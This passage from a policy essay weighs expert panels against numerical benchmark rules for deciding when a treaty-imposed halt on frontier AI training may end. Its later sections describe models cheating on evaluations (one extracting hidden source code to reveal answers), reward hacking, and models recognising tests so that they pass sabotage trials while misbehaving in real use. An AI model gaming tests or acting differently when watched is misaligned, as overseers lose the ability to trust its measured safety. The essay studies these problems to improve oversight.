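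Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid, because many people who understand frontier training work for the companies that want to restart it. When OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee in 2024, its original members included Altman and Pachocki, two of the company's leaders, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. A treaty could bar anyone with recent employment or shares in a developer. This would exclude some of the best-informed candidates, but the panel could still question them as witnesses.

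The burden of proof decides what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl and colleagues hold that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, which puts the burden on the developer. The mandate also has to set how sure the panel must be. A specialist who thinks a run has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe could approve it if asked whether it is probably safe, but should refuse it under the 1% limit from the earlier example.

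The voting rule determines how many of the remaining errors are of each type. Suppose each specialist judges a run wrongly one time in five, independently of the others.

| Votes needed to restart | Chance of approving an unsafe run | Chance of refusing a safe run |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 2% | 2% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 9 of 9 | 0.00005% | 87% |
| 3 of 3, as with OpenAI's vetoes | 0.8% | 49% |

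These figures overstate the panel's accuracy, since specialists who read the same reports will often make the same mistakes. If all nine wrongly judge one unsafe run in 20 to be safe, the panel will approve at least 5% of unsafe runs, even if approval requires a unanimous vote.

Written reasons let outsiders check whether the panel dealt with the evidence, and give a court something to review. A possible template is OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo Research, one of four outside organisations assessing its models. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will publish its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

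Dissents should be public too, because governments learn more from a 7–2 decision when they know what worried the two dissenters. According to thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's guidelines call for dissents written as pre-mortems, in which reviewers imagine that a project has failed and explain what might have caused it.

Finally, the mandate needs a default for a split panel. If the halt continues whenever fewer than seven members agree, a state can block every restart by leaving its four seats empty. If training may resume after a deadlock, the state that wants to restart has a reason to cause one. A fuller version of the panel clause might read:

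> A Party may resume training above 10²⁴ FLOP once seven of the nine panel members find that this training has less than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The Party must submit a safety case and bears the burden of proof. No member may have worked for an AI developer, or held shares in one, during the previous three years. Within 90 days, the panel shall publish its reasons, any dissents and the questions it could not answer. If fewer than seven members agree by then, the halt continues, and the Party may submit a new case after six months. An independent authority shall fill any seat that a Party leaves vacant for 60 days.

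The 1% is fixed in advance, but the members still have to judge whether a run falls below it.

### Pressure and unpredictability

Critics of panels worry that governments and companies can pressure panelists who have discretion. All three people who can veto OpenAI's training work for OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company in November 2026, alleging a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. A government could put similar pressure on specialists who depend on it for their next job.

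Supporters reply that a panel with real power can resist pressure better than one that only advises. Before the space shuttle Challenger's fatal launch, engineers could advise but had no veto, and the people who decided were under political pressure. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites this case to argue that several groups should have to approve a risky decision. thezvi would extend OpenAI's vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that they aren't all held at one level of management. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a board committee that oversees the company's safety decisions, but says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review them. An outside panel would need firmer powers than that, and members whom governments can't dismiss for an unwelcome vote.

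Benchmark thresholds are open to pressure too. States can bargain for an easy pass mark, and developers can dispute how testers score a borderline trial. thezvi concludes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that people determined to game rules will always find a way. This only partly answers the objection that panels can be pressured, because a panel always knows whose model it is judging, unlike negotiators who set a pass mark years ahead.

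The objection that a panel's decisions would be unpredictable is harder to answer. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would delay its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it established "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Outsiders couldn't tell from that statement how much evidence would be enough. Developers and rival states would have the same problem with a panel's standard.

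After a few decisions, developers could see from the panel's published reasons what had persuaded it. For the first decision, when no reasons would have been published yet, the panel could read a draft safety case early in the halt and tell the developer which evidence was missing.

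## Drafting costs, number of decisions and the cost of error

Both of the fuller clauses would take a lot of work, but at different times. Before anyone can use the numerical clause, a custodian has to write 4,800 different sabotage trials and the parties have to agree on how to score them. The panel clause needs a few pages of treaty text, but nine specialists then spend up to 90 days on every application. Which clause takes less work overall depends partly on how many applications there will be.

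Economists have studied this trade-off in law for half a century. Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, treated the precision of a law as a choice lawmakers could make to keep total costs down. Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* extended the idea by comparing the costs of rules and standards. Rules usually cost more to create, because lawmakers have to settle their content in advance. Standards make it more expensive for people to predict what the law requires and for judges to apply it. Lawmakers pay to draft a rule once, but the extra costs of a standard recur with every case, so rules look better the more often a situation comes up.

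Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, calls the public costs of rules front-loaded and those of standards back-loaded. Lawmakers who set a speed limit have to consider driving at 75 miles per hour in both dry and bad weather, and at higher speeds in dry weather. The drafters of Annex A would have a similar problem. If they expect ten kinds of AI system and working out a fair test for each costs $4 million, they spend $40 million before the first application. A panel only has to study the systems submitted to it.

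### The cost formula

Let F be the cost of drafting a test, a the cost of applying it once, e the chance that a decision is wrong, and L the loss from a wrong decision. Over n decisions,

total cost = F + n × (a + e × L)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a rule costs $40 million to draft and $1 million each time it is applied, while a standard costs $5 million to draft and $8 million each time. If the two tests are equally accurate, the cost of errors is the same for both and doesn't affect the comparison. Excluding that cost, n decisions cost 40 + n million dollars under the rule and 5 + 8n million under the standard. The totals are equal at five decisions, with the standard cheaper for fewer and the rule cheaper for more.

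Now suppose that each wrongful resumption causes a loss of $10 billion, and that 3% of decisions under the rule are wrongful resumptions, against 2% under the standard. The expected loss per decision is $300 million under the rule and $200 million under the standard. This $100 million difference far exceeds the $7 million that the rule saves per decision, so the standard is cheaper however many decisions there are. If the error rates are reversed, the rule is cheaper from the first decision.

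| Total cost in millions of dollars | 1 decision | 5 decisions | 20 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates, leaving out the cost of errors: rule | 41 | 45 | 60 |
| Equal error rates, leaving out the cost of errors: standard | 13 | 45 | 165 |
| Rule errs 3% of the time: rule | 341 | 1,545 | 6,060 |
| Standard errs 2% of the time: standard | 213 | 1,045 | 4,165 |
| Rule errs 2% of the time: rule | 241 | 1,045 | 4,060 |
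| Standard errs 3% of the time: standard | 313 | 1,545 | 6,165 |

If a wrong decision loses $10 billion, a 0.07 percentage point increase in the chance of error cancels out a saving of $7 million. The number of decisions therefore determines which test is better only if the two are almost equally accurate, or if errors cause much smaller losses. The costs of drafting and applying the law matter a great deal in most areas of law, where an error, such as misjudging whether a driver was going too fast, does limited harm. They matter much less for a decision to restart frontier training.

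### Simple and complex tests

The common complaint that rules are crude often compares a simple rule with a complex standard. Kaplow's distinction between timing and detail helps here, because a difference in error rates may reflect how detailed the tests are more than whether they are rules or standards. The original numerical clause depends on a single score, while the panel can consider everything. If the clause produces more errors, that may be because it omits relevant facts, and drafters can add some of them.

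For example, they could allow 1 failure in 1,000 for models that work for an hour at a time, but only 1 in 10,000 for models that work unsupervised for a week. The test would be more complicated, but it would still be a rule, because a developer could work out the result in advance. Korobkin makes the same point with a law that gives the mother custody in a divorce unless she is addicted to drugs. Standards can also be simple. A treaty could tell the panel to look only at the records of the sabotage trials and decide whether they were good enough.

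Suppose the extra provisions add $20 million to the drafting cost and $1 million to each use, and lower the rule's error rate from 3% to 2%. The lower error rate saves $100 million in expected losses per decision, so the provisions are worth adding even for a single use. The rule is now as accurate as the standard, and it becomes cheaper from the tenth decision.

However, drafters can only add facts they already know to be important, so even a very long rule can fail to cover a trick nobody has thought of, like the disguised login credential at OpenAI.

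### One global restart or approval of each run

Some halts would end with one global decision. If the parties make that decision once, and the tests are equally accurate, the standard costs $13 million and the rule $41 million. The drafters of the rule would have worked out tests for ten kinds of system and used the tests for only one. Even if the parties reject two applications to restart and approve the third, the standard costs $29 million and the rule $43 million.

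This comparison leaves out the cost to developers, who would be trying to meet the test throughout the halt, whether or not they had applied to resume training. Korobkin gives the example of a manufacturer that wants to put waste in a landfill near people's homes. If the law allows disposal "where reasonable", the manufacturer may have to study the health risks, the neighbourhood and the price of the alternatives to predict whether disposal would be legal. If a dozen AI developers each spend $2.5 million more on guessing what a panel wants than they would on practising a published test, the extra $30 million exceeds the $28 million that the standard saved.

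Korobkin notes that predicting how a standard will be applied costs less if the standard refers to what others in the same business do. Using such a standard here would be a bad way to save money, because the developers would in effect be setting their own test.

Under other halts, large training runs could restart one at a time, each with its own approval, as Scher and colleagues propose for medium-sized runs. With 40 applications a year, the rule would cost $240 million over five years and the standard about $1.6 billion. Finding enough specialists might be harder than finding the money. If each review takes 90 days, about ten would be open at any time, too many for a panel of nine to give each safety case its full attention. OpenAI's requirement of an approved safety justification for every agent task involves even more decisions, and nobody could convene nine specialists for each one.

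Repeated use also justifies spending more on drafting a rule. If $100 million of research lowers the rule's error rate by 0.1 percentage points and so saves $10 million per decision, it recovers its cost after ten decisions, though it would be a poor investment for a single restart. A clear rule may also reduce the number of applications. Korobkin expects more disputes to settle out of court under rules, because both sides can predict the result. Similarly, a developer whose model fails the practice trials has no reason to apply under a clear rule, but might still apply to a panel whose decision it can't predict.

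The advantage of rules depends on the decisions being alike. Korobkin thinks standards do better where the relevant facts vary a lot from case to case, and where the right answer to the same facts changes over time. For example, a manufacturer may be right to leave out an expensive safety device one year and wrong the next, once the device is cheaper. If the parties have to redraft Annex A every year at full cost, the rule is cheaper than the standard only if it is applied at least six times a year. It is still much cheaper at 40 applications a year, but not at two or three, even if the treaty lasts for decades and the total number of decisions is large.

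Finke's series of increases in permitted computation falls between the two kinds of halt. If each stage requires one decision, then at these prices the standard is cheaper for four stages and the rule is cheaper for six. But each stage would involve more capable models than the last, so a test drafted for the first stage might be wrong by the third.

Sunstein (1995), in *Problems with Rules*, suggests another way to reduce what lawmakers need to know. He favours rules that people can adapt privately, which assign entitlements without specifying the outcome. A treaty could give each state a yearly allowance of computation and let states trade it, so that no official has to decide which training runs are most useful. Trading could divide up computation that the parties already consider safe. It can't show that a run is safe, because a developer who buys another state's allowance can't also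 buy the consent of everyone the run might harm.

### Pricing the two errors separately

So far the examples have counted only wrongful resumptions. To include wrongful delays, let p again be the probability that training is unsafe, and R and D the losses from the two errors. If u is the chance that a test approves an unsafe run and v the chance that it refuses a safe one, then

expected loss from errors per decision = p × u × R + (1 − p) × v × D

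Suppose developers apply to start 100 training runs, 20 of which are unsafe. The rule is strict, approving 10% of the unsafe runs (u) and rejecting 30% of the safe ones (v). The specialists approve 15% of the unsafe runs but reject only 5% of the safe ones.

| | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs approved | 2 | 3 |
| Safe runs refused | 24 | 4 |
| All errors | 26 | 7 |
| Loss if R is $10 billion and D is $100 million | $22.4 billion | $30.4 billion |
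| Loss if R is $10 billion and D is $1 billion | $44 billion | $34 billion |

The specialists decide 93 cases correctly and the rule only 74, but the rule is still better if a wrongful delay costs less than about $500 million. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to compare tests unless wrongly delaying and wrongly resuming are about equally bad. Alaga and Schuett estimate that a pause could cost a developer "millions or even billions", a range that includes amounts above and below $500 million. So even people who agree about the danger of resuming could reasonably prefer different tests because they disagree about the cost of waiting.

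The share of unsafe applications, p, can also change. Kaplow argues that a rule is more likely to shape people's conduct when they can easily find out what it requires. If developers respond to a published test by making safer models, p falls, and there are fewer unsafe runs for the test to miss. If they only learn to pass the test, p stays the same and u rises.

### What it is worth to decide later

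With a standard, the parties decide what it requires later, when they know more. This is most useful when the decision is far off and the science is young. Suppose drafters have two candidate measures of safety and don't know which is right. A rule based on the right measure leads to wrongful resumption 1% of the time, and a rule based on the wrong one 4% of the time. If they choose now, with even odds of being right, the expected rate is 2.5%. If they wait five years and research raises those odds to 90%, the rate falls to 1.3%. At $10 billion per error, waiting saves an expected $120 million for a single restart.

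This strengthens the case for a standard when there will be one global decision many years from now. The gain is much smaller if developers will submit training runs next month, because the first decisions have to rely on what people know today. The parties also learn less if the halt slows safety research, which could happen under a treaty that restricts AI research as well as training.

But the parties can wait without adopting a standard. They could sign the treaty now and agree to write the numerical test in its fifth year, before anyone is allowed to apply. The test would benefit from the research done in the meantime, and developers would have no target until it was written, though they could practise for it after that. The benefit of waiting is a reason not to settle the content too early, but it doesn't by itself justify leaving the content open until a particular model is under review,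 when everyone knows who will gain from a pass.

### Unknown error rates and losses too large to price

The comparison depends mostly on the error rate, e, which is unknown for both clauses. Distinguishing a 3% error rate from a 2% one would take about 3,800 decisions under each test, at 5% significance and 80% power. A researcher would also need to know which decisions were wrong. If the parties refuse a run, nobody trains the model, so nobody finds out whether it would have been safe. An approved run might seem safe for years before it causes harm.

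Researchers could get some evidence by deliberately training small models to misbehave, giving the same models to a panel and to the sabotage evaluation, and counting how many each one missed. That would be a fair comparison on small models with known faults, but it might be weak evidence about a frontier model whose faults are unknown. Until somebody has run such comparisons, the 3% and 2% above are guesses, and swapping them would reverse the conclusion.

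Scher and colleagues are worried about human extinction, and $10 billion is far too low a figure for that loss. If governments value each of 8 billion lives at $10 million, the loss is $80 quadrillion. Reducing the chance of wrongful resumption by one in a million is then worth $80 billion, so the costs of drafting and applying the test hardly matter. If the loss is instead treated as infinite, a test that approves one unsafe run in a million and a test that approves half of them both have an infinite expected cost, so the formula can't be used to choose between them. Only a test that never let training resume would have a finite expected cost.

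A more practical approach is to limit the chance of catastrophe over the whole life of the treaty, then choose the test that causes the least delay within that limit. If every wrongful resumption ended in catastrophe, an error rate of 2% per decision would mean a 33% chance of at least one catastrophe in 20 decisions. To keep the chance below 1% over 200 training runs, the parties would need an error rate of about 1 in 20,000 per run. Repeated decisions therefore mean that a rule takes less effort per decision, but they also require it to be far more accurate. It's doubtful that anyone could show that either a rule or a panel was that accurate.

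### Pressure and biased judgment

The formula treats e as a constant, although officials may make more mistakes when a government or company is pushing them to let training resume. Suppose a panel wrongly resumes training 2% of the time in calm conditions and 5% of the time under pressure. Its average error rate is higher than the 3% assumed for the rule if it makes more than a third of its decisions under pressure. Most decisions in a costly halt would probably involve some pressure, so an estimate based on calm conditions would probably overstate the panel's accuracy. The error rate assumed for the rule may also be too low, since negotiators face pressure over the pass mark, and a state could threaten to leave the treaty when a model fails.

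Developers can also exploit what a panel doesn't know. If "acceptable risk" depends partly on the cost of better safeguards, the panel has to ask the developer for that cost, and the developer has a reason to exaggerate it. Once a numerical threshold is in force, developers gain nothing by exaggerating, although they might have done it earlier, while the parties were choosing the threshold.

Korobkin drops the usual economic assumption that people always respond rationally to the law, and argues that biases in judgment may affect rules and standards differently. One such bias is self-serving bias, the tendency to interpret evidence in one's own favour. "Acceptable risk" can be interpreted in many ways, so a developer could sincerely believe that its evidence was good enough while a rival state sincerely disagreed after reading the same evidence. They would be less likely to disagree sincerely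 about whether a model failed once or six times.

Hindsight bias makes an event look more predictable after it has happened. After an accident, people would probably say that the expert panel should have seen it coming. Panel members who expect this might refuse safe runs to protect themselves, since few people will blame them for a delay. Officials who apply a numerical test can defend themselves by pointing to the pass mark, whether or not it was a good one.

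### Standards that harden and rules that soften

Rules and standards can also turn into each other over time. Korobkin imagines a law that requires landlords to provide "habitable" apartments. A court decides that an apartment without heating is not habitable. The law is still a standard if a second court reaches the same result by considering the whole question again, but if that court relies on the first decision, the standard now contains a rule about heating. A panel could create a rule in the same way. If it refuses a run because overseers can't read the model's reasoning, and later panels cite that decision, developers will know that they need a model with readable reasoning.

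This weakens the argument that repetition favours rules. Suppose each of the panel's decisions makes the next one $1 million cheaper, until the cost has fallen from $8 million to $1 million. After eight decisions the standard has cost $41 million in total and the rule $48 million. By then the panel's decisions have given the parties a set of rules that they did not pay to draft in advance. Each further decision costs $1 million under either approach, so the standard remains $7 million cheaper.

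Those rules will be good only if the early cases were typical. Schauer warns that a concrete case can distort the law made from it when the case doesn't represent those the law will later cover. The first application after a halt might come from a small developer with an unusually transparent model. If the panel approves the application because the model's reasoning is easy to read, a larger developer could rely on that decision for a model whose written reasoning leaves out important steps.

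The panel could avoid this by deciding each case narrowly, on its facts. Sunstein (2006), in *Problems with Minimalism*, argues that narrow decisions often severely burden later decision-makers and may lead to more errors. He thinks a general preference for narrow rulings is no easier to defend than a general preference for rules. For a panel, narrow reasons make sense while it has seen only one or two models. By the twentieth application, they would mostly make developers and future members repeat the same work.

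Rules can also become more like standards. In Korobkin's example, a speed limit of 65 miles per hour is still a rule if courts occasionally excuse a driver who is taking a sick friend to hospital, but it begins to work like a standard if they often excuse drivers for reasons nobody could have predicted. The same would happen to the numerical clause if the parties kept excusing failures as flukes. They would then have paid $40 million to draft a rule and would still be paying $8 million per decision to argue about exceptions, which is more expensive than using either clause as intended.

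Sunstein nevertheless thinks officials and citizens may sometimes soften a rigid rule, as long as they do it legitimately. A one-off correction to a badly designed trial would take little effort and might prevent years of wrongful delay. The safest correction would apply to all future applicants and be made before anyone knows which models it would help.

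## Whether benchmark scores keep their meaning

The parties to a treaty might apply its numerical clause years after they wrote it, to models that didn't exist when they chose the pass mark. The error rates in the previous section depend on a score still meaning what it meant at signing. The meaning of AI benchmark scores has often changed within even a year or two.

### Saturated tests

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. The best Tier 4 score was about 5% at the launch in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version. If negotiators had picked 50% as a distant limit on capability in July 2025, a model would have passed it within 14 months.

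According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the corrected version has 43 problems, two of them public, so Astra's 97.6% would be 40 right answers out of the 41 private problems. Such a benchmark is saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for their scores to distinguish them. A far more capable successor to Astra could solve only one more private problem.

A safety evaluation saturates when no model fails any of its scenarios. The models may all be safe, or the scenarios may no longer expose their flaws, and the parties can't tell which from the score alone.

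### Faulty items

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. A model reads a bug report and writes a fix, and hidden software tests check whether the fix works. Three engineers independently checked each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) re-examined 138 problems that one of the company's models couldn't reliably solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many of the hidden tests required details that the problem never mentioned. One test failed any solution that didn't include a function called "get_annotation".

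Of the benchmark's 500 problems, 82 are faulty. If nobody can solve those honestly and the other 418 are sound, the highest honest score is 83.6%. Only models that had somehow seen the answers could then meet a treaty threshold of 90%.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, but NeuronFeed reports that the company later found breaking flaws in about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. FrontierMath also had flawed problems, although expert mathematicians had written and vetted them. In January 2026, Epoch AI changed several models' scores after finding a faulty grader for one problem and a faulty statement of another, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In May, Epoch AI warned in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together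 42% of the original 350.

Annex A could contain trials that wrongly fail a safe model and trials that can't catch misbehaviour, but the parties would probably notice only the first kind. The fuller numerical clause allows one failure in 4,800 trials. If 1% of the trials wrongly fail a safe model, that model gets about 48 failures, and its developer complains until somebody finds the mistake. Nobody complains about a trial that can't catch misbehaviour. If 30% of the trials have this fault, only 3,360 provide any evidence, and a pass shows a failure rate below 1.4 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000.

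OpenAI's audit had the same bias because it covered only problems that a model had failed. Whoever maintains a safety test would also have to score known acts of sabotage with it and check whether they count as failures.

### Test set-up and scoring

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can see, use and remember. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, published two best scores for Astra on the same day, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

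With the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes between requests. The second harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories, using features OpenAI designed. The amount of reasoning also affected scores, but not predictably. On the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off, 17.5% on the low setting and 62.7% on the maximum.

ARC Prize defends both results, the one from the standard harness because it compares different companies' models on equal terms, and the other because it shows what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. A treaty drafter has to choose between the two approaches. Under the fuller numerical clause, each model gets the tools that its developer's own staff give it, which is closer to real use but means that two laboratories' models take somewhat different tests. The results are also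 easy to mix up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, to scores from two different harnesses, and acknowledges that TNW had printed it too.

Even with a fixed harness, testers have to decide what counts as success. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task the model completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with that set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

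| How METR counted the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

A treaty that banned models with a horizon above 48 hours would have allowed Sol under METR's usual method and banned it under the other two. The usual method would also reward cheating under a capability limit, since a model that cheats more looks less capable. That method put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on expert judgment, concluding from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the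 best existing models.

### Goodhart's law and misspecified rules

All these problems can arise even when nobody has much to gain from a particular score. Passing a resumption test would be worth billions of dollars to developers. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control.

Models that rarely fail a sabotage evaluation today may also be safer in general, because the training that made them follow instructions worked across settings. Once a pass allows training to restart, developers have a reason to look for the easiest way to pass, which might be narrow training on scenarios that contain logs and passwords. The failure rate in the evaluation would then fall while behaviour elsewhere stayed the same.

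*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the legal research institute LawAI, describes an equivalent problem in law. Like Schauer's "No dogs" sign, many rules rely on a proxy for what lawmakers want. Such a rule is misspecified if following the proxy doesn't serve that purpose. The article takes the idea from AI research. OpenAI once trained a system on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points instead of for winning. The system learned to score more by driving in circles, collecting bonuses and crashing into other boats, and it never finished the race.

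In an example from arms control, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1967 not to place nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth. The Soviet Union then fielded missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, so they were never technically "in orbit". The two states did not agree on a ban covering these missiles until 1979.

A proxy can also fail without anyone exploiting it. In 1991 the US government restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined as machines capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers improved, the government raised the threshold in six steps, reaching 85,000 million by the end of 2000. But by the late 1990s buyers could link cheap computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, which no limit on a single machine could prevent. The government kept this measure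 until 2006. A resumption test could fail in the same way if the parties kept adjusting the pass mark of an evaluation that had stopped measuring safety.

### Training on the test

A developer can spoil a benchmark by accident, because models train on public text and some of it contains the test. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about problems in SWE-bench Verified. In some cases, all three reproduced the official fix or the exact wording of the problem, and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning drew on memorized release notes for the software, which gave a detail missing from the problem.

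Leaks may do more damage to a safety test, because a model doesn't need to have seen the actual trials. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Deckenbach and colleagues suggesting that general knowledge about evaluations that models learn in training can make them behave more safely, even when they never mention a test. If so, published papers on how testers build sabotage scenarios could weaken Annex A even if the custodian kept every trial secret.

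### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the pollution controls fully during it. On the road, the software cut the controls back, and the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. The laboratory instruments worked correctly, and researchers found the difference by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving. US regulators accused the company in 2015.

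An AI model could learn in training to behave differently when tested, without anyone intending it as Volkswagen's engineers did. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models by asking each whether records of AI conversations and computer work came from tests or from real use. Its main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies scored higher than its predecessors. Li and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 openly mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in its training and 80% by the end.

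A model's ability to recognise tests matters more for safety benchmarks than for capability benchmarks. A model that recognises a mathematics test still has to solve the problem, so it can hide an ability more easily than it can fake one. But it can pass a sabotage trial it recognises just by not tampering with the log, even if it would tamper with it outside a test.

Suppose a model commits sabotage in 5 of every 1,000 real tasks, but never in a trial it recognises as a test. Under the fuller numerical clause, it takes 4,800 trials and may fail at most one.

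| Share of trials the model recognises | Expected failures | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | About 1 in a billion |
| 90% | 2.4 | 31% |
| 99% | 0.24 | 98% |
| All | 0 | 100% |

The model is five times worse than the clause permits, and at 99% recognition it almost always passes. (An AUROC of 0.89 doesn't mean that a model recognises 89% of trials, so nobody can read the right row off the published figures.)

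A model's silence about being tested is weak evidence that it took a trial for real, so testers can't rely on throwing out only the trials in which it mentions a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six models whose internal workings are open to researchers. In every one, a simple statistical probe could separate test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activity. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers did. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found very few open mentions of testing, and warns that models are probably sometimes aware without revealing it.

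Researchers still dispute how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments in which misbehaviour increased when researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to awareness. Knecht and colleagues added or removed open statements of awareness in a model's reasoning and found at most small effects on its answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, so a model can have only the first. Some models may behave worse in a test because they assume that nothing in a simulation has consequences.

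This disagreement is a good reason not to dismiss every safety score, but it does little to help a developer who bears the burden of proof. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues formally that almost any consistent difference between tests and real use, such as the structure of the prompts, is enough to let a model behave differently in the two. Testers who see only the test results can't find out whether it does. According to Heidari and colleagues, one outside evaluator has already declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

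### More realistic trials

The obvious response is to make trials look like real work. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) report in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that the UK's AI Security Institute tried this with four models acting as research assistants inside an AI company. The institute copied the tools and message format of a real programming assistant. On ordinary tasks, even the best model could tell the imitation from real use only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

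It worked less well for the sabotage trials, which the models still found more test-like than real use. Souly and colleagues think this may be unavoidable for some risks, since a chance to sabotage safety research rarely comes up in a model's normal work, and a well-informed model could reasonably be suspicious. They found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models, but said that evaluation awareness complicated the result. Their automated grader flagged some attempts, but when people read a sample of these, every one was a false alarm. A clause that counted the grader's verdicts would have treated them all as failures.

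Another approach is to adjust the model's internal activity. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then made such adjustments until it behaved in tests as it did with real users. This is promising because it doesn't depend on the model mistaking a test for real use. But it requires access to the model's internals, which developers guard closely, and the researchers knew what the hidden behaviour was because they had trained the model to have it. With a frontier model, they would have to establish that the adjustment had removed the model's recognition of tests and changed nothing else.

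### What secrecy, independence, batteries and margins can fix

Supporters of numerical tests can accept all these failures but argue that better administration would fix most of them. Secret trials, which the fuller numerical clause already requires, make it much harder to memorise answers, and regularly replacing them limits the damage from leaks and saturation. Neither measure stops a model from recognising that it is being tested. Secrecy also makes faulty items harder to find because fewer people can check them, and it depends on who has access to the trials. FrontierMath's main problem sets are private, but OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to part of it.

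An independent tester can give every developer's model the same harness and scoring rules, and can report more than the most flattering result. The tester must still decide which harness and scoring rules are right, as ARC Prize and METR both found. The tester also needs legal protection. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI block conclusions based on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but tells readers not to treat the arrangement as robust formal oversight.

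Using several different tests limits the harm from one faulty or leaked test and prevents a developer from passing by training for a single kind of scenario. But the tests may share a weakness. Three of the most capable models that Li and colleagues studied recognised most of the benchmarks they examined as tests, so a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could pass them all. Requiring a model to pass every test also makes wrongful delay more likely. A model ten times better than the limit passes the fuller clause 92% of the time, but it would fail at least one of ten independent tests of that difficulty 57% of the time.

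A margin of safety means setting the pass mark well beyond what the parties need. It can compensate for bad luck and a modest number of faulty trials, but not reliably for a model recognising that it is being tested. If a model recognises 99% of trials as tests and behaves well in all of those, the measured failure rate is 100 times too low. The parties would then need a hundredfold margin, and no margin would be large enough if the model recognised every trial.

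METR might also become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults than Sol, since they could have learned to avoid detection. It found Sol's visible misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI could also detect something worse. METR thinks that outsiders couldn't tell whether a model was well behaved or avoiding detection with ordinary tests before release, and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

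*The Governance Misspecification Problem* suggests writing a rule's purpose into its text and requiring regular reviews of whether the proxy still serves it. The parties could state that the sabotage evaluation exists to show that training is safe, and that a pass doesn't count once there is good evidence that the evaluation no longer shows this. The article acknowledges that there is little evidence on whether purpose clauses work. This clause would also require someone to judge when the evidence was good enough, and supporters of a fixed number hoped to avoid that discretion.

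## How reliably experts judge and what structured elicitation adds

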